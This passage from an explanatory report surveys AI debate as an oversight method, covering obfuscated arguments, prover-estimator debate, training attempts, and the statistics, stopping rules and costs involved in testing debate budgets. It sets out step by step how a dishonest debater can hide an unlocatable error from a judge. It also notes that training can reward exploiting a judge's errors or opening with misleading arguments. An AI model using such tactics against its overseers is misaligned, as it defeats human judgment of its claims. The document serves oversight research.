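The experiment had no word limit and didn't vary the number of rounds. In the one round the experimenter published, both speeches were more than 300 words long, so a full transcript would be around 2,000 words. Five checks could cover only a small part of that. Shorter speeches would have let the same five checks cover a larger share of the claims, but we don't know whether they would have helped the judge choose better claims to check. The wrong side was also not very persuasive, since the 70B judge almost always rejected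 it without any checks.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In all of these examples, somebody in the debate could tell which claim was false. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often prevent that with what they call an *obfuscated argument*. Both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong, so it must contain an error, but neither can say where the error is. Their method for building one goes roughly as follows:

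1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Pick a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
3. Check that the claim would support your answer if the judge accepted it, and that an honest debater might say it.
4. Argue that the claim is true and that your answer follows from it.
5. Defend these new claims in the same way, and keep going.

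An example in formal logic shows why the error becomes harder to find. Suppose Alice has to defend a false statement, F. She picks a statement, A, that has a 50% chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". If A is true, "A implies F" is false, because a true statement can't imply a false one. If A is false, "A implies F" is true, because in formal logic a false statement implies anything. So exactly one of her two assertions is false, and nobody knows which.

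Alice then defends each assertion with two more. To support A, she picks another uncertain statement, B, and asserts "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A". She does the same for "A implies F" with a third statement, C. Exactly one of these four assertions is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten levels there are 1,024 assertions, only one of them false.

Barnes and Christiano give another example with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that the number is not prime, but nobody has factored it. A dishonest debater who claims that it has no prime factors can pick a number X and say that there are no factors below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the opponent can't say which without learning something about the factors.

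In the prime-counting debate described earlier, Bob could keep narrowing down where the mistake was because he knew the true count for each half of the range. Here he can only guess which half to challenge.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate in practice, because the honest side could probably persuade the judge that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime, so the opponent's failure to find a factor proves little. The physics arguments were more worrying because they looked like ordinary honest reasoning. They thought they could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying.

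An honest argument can also be long, and a single mistake may be enough to defeat it. One honest argument tree had more than 20 claims by the time one branch was complete. A dishonest opponent can say that the argument contains an error nobody can be expected to find, which is exactly what an honest debater has to say about an obfuscated argument. Checking one step rarely helps the judge tell the two arguments apart, because the step will be correct every time in the honest one and almost every time in the dishonest one.

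A judge who trusts any argument in which nobody has found an error will accept obfuscated arguments, but rejecting long arguments on suspicion would mean rejecting sound ones too. Michael and colleagues raised the related concern that if both debaters played as well as possible, their arguments might become too complex for the judge and the debate might end in a stalemate.

The evidence that this happens is informal. Barnes and Christiano didn't systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws, and they said it was less obvious how much the tactic helps in free-text debates, where a dishonest debater already has easier ways to confuse people. Even so, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, the UK AI Security Institute's outline of how one might argue that a system trained through debate is safe, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the requirements for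 such a case.

### Why neither more rounds nor more words help

Extra rounds normally help the honest debater, who can use each one to move the debate closer to the error. With an obfuscated argument, the honest debater doesn't know where the error is. In the logic example, Bob has an even chance of choosing the right branch in each round, so each extra round halves his chance of reaching the false claim. After ten rounds, that chance is 1 in 1,024. If he misses the false claim, the judge sees a true statement and has no reason to rule against Alice.

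Extra words don't help Bob find the false claim either. The debaters could write out the whole argument for the judge to check, but 1,024 claims of 15 words each come to about 15,000 words. Reading them would take 68 minutes, and someone would still have to decide whether each claim is true. Ten more levels would bring the total to more than a million claims.

Barnes and Christiano accept that writing out the full argument works when it is short enough. A reader of their post suggested that each debater write a full argument first and then quote weak passages from the other's during the debate. One of the researchers replied that they expected to run debates in roughly this way in practice, but that it restricts debate to questions whose full argument a debater can write down.

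Many questions may fail that test. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI's own reasoning can be quite short while the version a person could follow is too long for the AI to produce, because a layperson needs the argument without the concepts that experts use to compress a lot of experience. In the program-review example, the author would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every possible objection in advance.

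A tight word limit can stop a debater from hiding an error in the text of a speech, but it doesn't stop obfuscation when the error lies in parts of the argument that nobody has written out.

Another reader suggested that the honest side open a separate debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The researchers considered this the obvious next step but doubted that it would always work, because an expert's reasons for suspicion can be hard to defend. For example, a physicist may be suspicious only because they have learned from many problems that a certain approach gets messy.

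Barnes and Christiano concluded that a large argument can be trusted only if it is small enough that picking steps at random would turn up an error, or robust enough that its conclusion would be wrong only if many steps were wrong.

### Making the dishonest side find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* builds on the second situation. In the usual format, Alice makes claims and Bob has to point out the false one. In *prover-estimator debate*, Bob only has to estimate the probability that each claim is true. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

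If Alice says the probability is too low, her reward is the truth of the claim (1 for true, 0 for false) minus Bob's probability. If she says it is too high, the sign is reversed. Bob's reward is the negative of hers. A person judges the claim in the last round. In earlier rounds, the protocol compares Bob's probability for a claim with what his probabilities for its supporting claims imply, so he loses points if his estimates are inconsistent.

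In the earlier RSA example, Alice says that there are no factors below X and none above it. Bob knows that one of these claims is false and that each has a 50% chance of being true, and he can now say exactly that. Alice can say that 50% is too low for the first claim, but she then gains 0.5 if it is true and loses 0.5 if it is false. Unless she knows where the factors are, she breaks even on average.

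The same holds for longer arguments. If one of ten steps is wrong and nobody knows which, Bob gives each a 90% chance of being right. Alice can pick one and say that 90% is too low, but she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero. Obfuscating therefore gains her nothing, and a wrong answer loses her the small reward she earns at the start, which depends on how likely Bob thinks her original answer is.

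### What prover-estimator debate requires

Bob can also abuse this format by spreading small doubts over a sound argument. Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on all three of her claims, and all are true. Bob can deny the conclusion by saying that one claim is false and giving each a 67% chance of being true, so each probability is off by only a third. If any two of the claims were enough to support the conclusion, he would have to say that two are false and give each a 33% chance. Each probability would then be off by two thirds, and Alice would earn twice as much for exposing him.

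The paper calls an argument *stable* if small changes in the probabilities of its claims can't greatly change its conclusion. It measures stability with ρ, a number from earlier work by Li and colleagues. ρ is 3 for the argument that needs all three claims and 1.5 for the one that needs any two. When the debate goes d levels deep, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). With five levels, this is 1/729 for the first argument and about 1/11 for the second. The smaller the reward, the more debates a training run needs before the reward has any effect.

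Alice needs only one stable argument for each answer. She must also be able to judge correctly every claim that might come up, and the person deciding the last claim must be right. The protocol is designed to err on the side of safety. If Alice can't find a stable argument, it rejects her answer even if it is correct, but it still doesn't reward wrong answers. Mathematical proofs are a poor fit because one wrong step invalidates them, so the paper suggests having debaters prove mathematical claims in Lean and using prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

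The theory's upper bound on the computing Bob needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims Alice makes in each round. This factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten. Bob may need much less computing in practice, but the bound is a reason to prefer many rounds with a few claims each over a few rounds with many.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the proof of its main theorem fail, and three of the researchers corrected the error in the July 2026 version. The results hold only on average over many questions, so they describe what training would reward and don't guarantee a correct verdict in any single debate.

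### An attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two language models to play the prover and the estimator. They began with the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and later tried models with three and eight billion parameters. The questions came from QuALITY, and larger commercial models stood in for the human judge.

They trained the estimator to match its probabilities to the judge's verdicts by penalizing the squared difference between the two. They updated it five times for every update to the prover, following the original paper's recommendation that the estimator always be close to its best response before the prover changes.

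Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover's behaviour barely changed, with its average reward mostly negative. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the prover's claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator gave every claim a probability close to 50%, even though it could read the story. A capable prover should have been able to exploit this easily, gaining about half a point for any claim whose truth it knew.

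Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and comes from a mismatch between what the protocol rewards and what this kind of training can teach. Their evidence doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the models were too small to break a question into sensible parts. They list model size among their limitations, and the largest model took four days to complete 120 training steps.

They also kept the debates shallow and didn't build any arguments with hidden flaws, so their experiment doesn't show whether the format resists obfuscation. They say their results don't refute the theory. Before testing it on obfuscated arguments, they would make the judge's verdicts more consistent, collect well-formed sets of claims and train the estimator separately on those sets.

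## How can a debate budget be tested fairly and chosen?

A fair test of a debate budget varies the number of rounds separately from the length of the speeches, keeps everything else equal, and uses enough questions to detect a difference of a few points. None of the experiments described so far does all of this. Choosing a budget also means weighing any gain in accuracy against the judge's time and the computing the debate uses.

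### Varying rounds and speech length separately

A grid in which each setting triples can separate the effect of extra rebuttals from that of extra reading. This grid shows the total words in a two-debater transcript.

| | 50 words a speech | 150 words a speech | 450 words a speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 100 | 300 | 900 |
| 3 rounds | 300 | 900 | 2,700 |
| 9 rounds | 900 | 2,700 | 8,100 |

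Going down a column adds rounds and lengthens the transcript. Going diagonally, from one round of 450-word speeches to nine rounds of 50-word speeches, adds rebuttals but keeps the total at 900 words. If accuracy rises down the columns but not along the diagonal, judges are benefiting from the extra text rather than the rebuttals. Most experimenters could skip the 8,100-word debate, which takes 36 minutes to read.

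### Keeping the rest of the experiment equal

A fair comparison gives consultancy the same total word count as debate, so a consultant gets twice as many words per speech as a debater, as in Khan and colleagues' equal-length control. Debate also uses more computing because it has a second speaker. To test whether the extra computing explained debate's lead on programming problems, Elasky and colleagues ran two independent consultants on each problem. Adding the second consultant raised the larger Qwen judge's macro-F1 by 2.1 points, which could be chance (p = 0.24), and lowered the smaller Qwen judge's by 5.6 points (p = 0.003).

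The judge's instructions can matter as much as the format. When Elasky and colleagues gave the larger Qwen judge simpler instructions, its score with consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.774, and debate's lead fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. An experimenter who refines the instructions for one format has to put the same effort into the others.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to using judge accuracy for these comparisons at all, because accuracy under consultancy depends on how often the consultant argues for the wrong answer. They measure how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth:

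agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false).

Here p(true) is the probability the judge assigns to the correct answer when the AI argues for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge assigns to the wrong answer when the AI argues for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is 0.29. On this measure, consultancy did worse than having the judge answer without help. A test of budgets should therefore include an unaided judge as well as a consultant.

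Researchers should also keep the amount of optimisation per speech constant. If they pick each speech from 16 drafts, a one-round debate between two debaters takes 32 drafts and a three-round debate takes 96. Using all 96 on the one-round debate would mean picking each speech from 48, so its speeches would be more heavily optimised. Keeping 16 drafts per speech avoids this, but the longer debate then takes three times as much compute to produce, which the researchers should report.

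Methods are harder to compare fairly when they involve training. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate (how much each training step changes the model) to a quarter in their debate runs to keep them stable. Comparing debate with solution-only training after the same number of steps would therefore have disadvantaged debate.

### Questions that can use the extra rounds

Extra rounds can't help if the first one settles the question. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found no significant difference between two turns and four on 100 school mathematics problems. They suspected that the problems were too simple, because in theory extra turns help only with harder classes of question. In hidden-passage debates, researchers could run a pilot and keep the questions on which debaters still find new quotations in the third round.

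In proposer-critic debate, rebuttals mostly matter when the critic disagrees with the solution. Suppose the critic disagrees on a quarter of questions, and rebuttals raise the judge's accuracy on those from 50% to 70%. If accuracy on the rest stays at 90%, overall accuracy rises from 80% to 85%. Detecting that five-point rise takes about 900 judgements with rebuttals and 900 without, but detecting the 20-point rise on disputed questions takes about 90 of each. Researchers can select the disputed questions fairly because they can identify them before any rebuttal starts.

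### How many judgements a test needs

The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, the number of independent judgements needed in each condition is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two error rates. Distinguishing 80% from 85% requires n = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 900. Distinguishing 80% from 90% requires about 200.

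Comparing one round with three is feasible even with human judges. At nine minutes each, 1,800 judgements would take 270 hours, about a quarter of the more than 1,000 hours that Khan and colleagues' judges spent on their trials.

The *standard error* of an accuracy is the typical size of its chance error. For an accuracy p measured over n judgements, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). The table uses p = 75% and assumes one judgement per question, with different questions in each condition. The last column shows the smallest gap in accuracy between conditions that a study of that size would detect 80% of the time.

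| Study | Questions | Standard error (points) | Detectable gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 47 | 6.3 | 25 |
| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues | 100 | 4.3 | 17 |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024, one task | 128 | 3.8 | 15 |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | 400 | 2.2 | 9 |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024, five tasks pooled | 640 | 1.7 | 7 |
| Elasky and colleagues, code | 976 | 1.4 | 5.5 |

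By this standard, every study in the table could have missed a five-point effect of extra rounds. The first row is too pessimistic because each of the 47 questions had many judgements. The true standard error is between 2.0 points, which assumes that the roughly 480 judgements of debates were fully independent, and 6.3 points, which assumes that everyone judging the same question agreed.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to calculate the standard error when questions come in related groups, such as several questions about one story. On one reading-comprehension test, the corrected standard error was three times the naive one. The responses from the safety panel tested by Lin and colleagues are also grouped, and on a larger scale, because the 11,100 responses come from only 100 harmful requests.

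### Reusing the same questions

Most of these studies had more statistical power than the table suggests because they judged the same questions in each condition. With this design, the number of questions needed to detect an accuracy gap of δ is about 7.85 × (d − δ²)/δ², where d is the share of questions the judge gets right in only one of the two conditions.

| Share of questions with a different result (d) | Questions needed to detect 5 points |
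|---|---|
| 29%, as if the verdicts were unrelated | 900 |
| 15% | 460 |
| 10% | 310 |

In Elasky and colleagues' code debates, rebuttals changed 36 of the larger Qwen judge's 976 verdicts (d = 3.7%). The experiment could have detected a change in accuracy of about 1.7 points, so it is good evidence that rebuttals do little for this judge's accuracy on finished solutions. For the smaller Qwen judge, rebuttals changed 132 of 988 verdicts, and the smallest detectable change in accuracy was 3.3 points.

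Kenton and colleagues' 2024 comparison of one round with three is less conclusive. If one in ten results differed between the two, the smallest difference they could detect would be 3.5 points with all five tasks pooled, but about 8 points on any single task. Elasky and colleagues did a similar calculation for debate against consultancy, using the two model pairs that showed no benefit on code. They concluded that debate adds at most about three to five points for those pairs on code, which is a weaker claim than saying it adds nothing.

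People remember questions they have already judged, so researchers can give the one-round version of each question to some judges and the three-round version to others, rotating the questions so that each judge sees both lengths. Having several judges per question helps average out individual mistakes.

The same applies to AI judges, whose answers vary from run to run. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports that this randomness is usually larger than the variation caused by the choice of questions. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. In a debate test, researchers should rerun the debaters as well as the judge, since the speeches also vary. Miller advises against making the model always give its most likely answer, because this can turn noise that repeated sampling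 would remove into noise that it can't.

Showing that extra rounds help more when speeches are short takes more data than showing that they help on average. In a two-by-two grid of round counts and speech lengths, the estimated difference in benefit has twice the standard error of the average effect of rounds, so detecting a difference as large as that effect takes four times as many judgements.

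### Fixed lengths, judges who stop and stopping rules

A fixed number of rounds is the easiest budget to test, but it gives easy questions as many rounds as hard ones. Letting the judge end the debate, as Michael and colleagues did, saves time, but the judge may stop before anyone has challenged a mistake. A third option is a rule that ends the debate when another round seems unlikely to change the result.

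Most recent work on stopping rules is about *multi-agent debate*, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. No model has to defend a wrong answer, and usually no outside judge decides the outcome.

| System | What ends the discussion | Saving | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Results stay stable for two rounds | 2 to 8 rounds instead of 10 | 0 to 1.03 points lower |
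| Morandi, school mathematics | Enough evidence of agreement | 4.06 model calls instead of 15 | 97% instead of 99% |
| Morandi, general knowledge | Same rule | None; cost rose 2.1 times | 94.2% instead of 93.8% |

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, had seven copies of a model discuss each question and vote. After each round, they counted how many copies were right on each question, and they stopped when the distribution of these counts across questions had barely changed twice in a row. Counting correct votes requires an answer key, so an overseer without one would have to track how the votes split. Stable votes can still be wrong. On one test, after two rounds of discussion, most groups had all seven copies right or all seven wrong.

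In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Morandi (2026) chose when to end a debate using a statistical test that Abraham Wald devised for deciding when to stop collecting data. After each round, an AI model scores how far the debaters agree, from 0 to 1. The test converts the score into evidence for or against real agreement, adds it to the total from earlier rounds and ends the debate when the total goes above 2.94 or below −2.94. In Morandi's worked example, a score of 0.85 adds 4.71 and ends the debate at once. By the same formula, a score of 0.6 adds about 0.9, so the debate would stop after four such rounds.

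This rule nearly always stopped discussions of school mathematics after one round. On general-knowledge questions, the agreement score didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and 99.5% of discussions ran to the eight-round maximum. Morandi sees such long runs as a useful warning that the score is uninformative for the task. Trying the rule on 40 questions with known answers, as many as Morandi used to set it, would reveal the problem before anyone used the full budget.

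Other systems sometimes decline to answer, or skip the debate altogether. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) describes a rule that answers only when the estimated chance of error is low enough, and otherwise defers. The user sets the budget in advance as the highest acceptable chance of a wrong answer, not as an amount of computing. In tests, the rule used at most 12% of that allowance and was up to 97% accurate on the questions it did not defer. *SELENE* first predicts whether a question needs debate. It cut token use by nearly half while improving accuracy, partly through a new way of combining verdicts.

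A complicated rule may not beat a short fixed debate. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) found that short fixed debates had the best average accuracy and the lowest cost. Accuracy was close to its peak from the second round to the fifth. Adaptive stopping helped on some tasks but cost more.

### Which rules would work with a judge

Many of these rules would fail in a debate with assigned sides. *HCP-MAD* (2026), for instance, ends a two-model discussion if the models agree, repeatedly swap answers, or both stick to their answers. Debaters with assigned sides never change their answers, so the rule would stop every debate early.

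Repetition is a better signal for when to stop. Lin and colleagues' panel stops when a speech is at least 85% similar to an earlier one, and this rule would also work when debaters are assigned sides. Another option is to record the judge's probability after every round and stop when it has barely changed for two rounds, with a minimum of two rounds so that each side can reply. No published test has compared such a rule with fixed lengths for a human judge.

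Two systems come closer to judged debate. In *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024), AI advocates argue for competing answers, and the multi-round version has a limited budget. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trains one model both to stop the discussion and to pick the answer. On school mathematics, it was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 81.8% when the length was fixed at three rounds. When the model only chose when to stop, accuracy was 79.4% or 80.4%, depending on how the answer was picked. Some of the benefit credited to adaptive stopping may therefore come from a better final decision.

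Stopping rules add a risk in training. If the debate ends once the judge's opinion settles, a debater can learn to open with a misleading argument so persuasive that the opponent has little time to answer it. With a fixed length, a persuasive opening can't shorten the debate.

### Accuracy per minute and per dollar

Debate budgets can be compared by how much useful signal the verdicts give per minute. If errors are random, the number of verdicts needed to learn which of two behaviours is better is proportional to 1/(2p − 1)², where p is judge accuracy. The signal per minute is therefore (2p − 1)² divided by the minutes per verdict. Simply dividing accuracy by time would rank a coin toss above any debate, because a coin toss is 50% accurate and takes no time.

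The next table compares a solution and one critique with a three-round debate. It assumes 150-word speeches, a reading speed of 225 words a minute and five minutes of thinking per verdict. The accuracies are hypothetical.

| | One critique | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Words to read | 300 | 900 |
| Minutes per verdict | 6.3 | 9.0 |
| Judge accuracy | 80% | 85% |
| Signal per minute | 0.057 | 0.054 |
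| Signal per minute of reading alone | 0.27 | 0.12 |

Even with a five-point advantage, three rounds are slightly worse value and would need about 86% accuracy to break even. If reading were the only cost, even 100% accuracy would not be enough. Longer debates are therefore easiest to justify when each verdict has a large fixed cost, such as a specialist learning the background to a question.

For AI judges, the relevant cost is usually computing. These figures use Elasky and colleagues' results on logic puzzles, where most of the gain came from the critic's opening. The cost given for the opening includes the judge's own work, so the opening's true gain per dollar is at least as high as the figure shown.

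| Models | What the judge also reads | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Extra cost per puzzle | Points per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Critic's opening | 17.7 | At most $0.13 | At least 136 |
| Gemini | Rebuttals | 1.0 | $0.36 | 3 |
| Claude | Critic's opening | 14.0 | At most $0.76 | At least 18 |
| Claude | Rebuttals | 1.2 | $0.79 | 1.5 |

For each extra dollar that Lin and colleagues' panel cost per 10,000 responses, its agreement with people rose by 0.076 in the first round, 0.026 in the second and 0.035 in the third, then fell. Replacing the three-round panel with GPT-4o judging alone raised agreement by only 0.005 per extra dollar at mid-2025 prices, so on this task adding a third round was a cheaper way to improve agreement than switching to a stronger judge.

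These measures assume that errors are random, but training rewards a model for exploiting systematic errors. Researchers therefore need to repeat the comparison during training, using new answers from the model.

Researchers should also choose the budget on one set of questions and measure its accuracy on another. If five settings are equally accurate and each is tested on its own 400 questions, the highest score will on average be about 2.5 points above the true accuracy.
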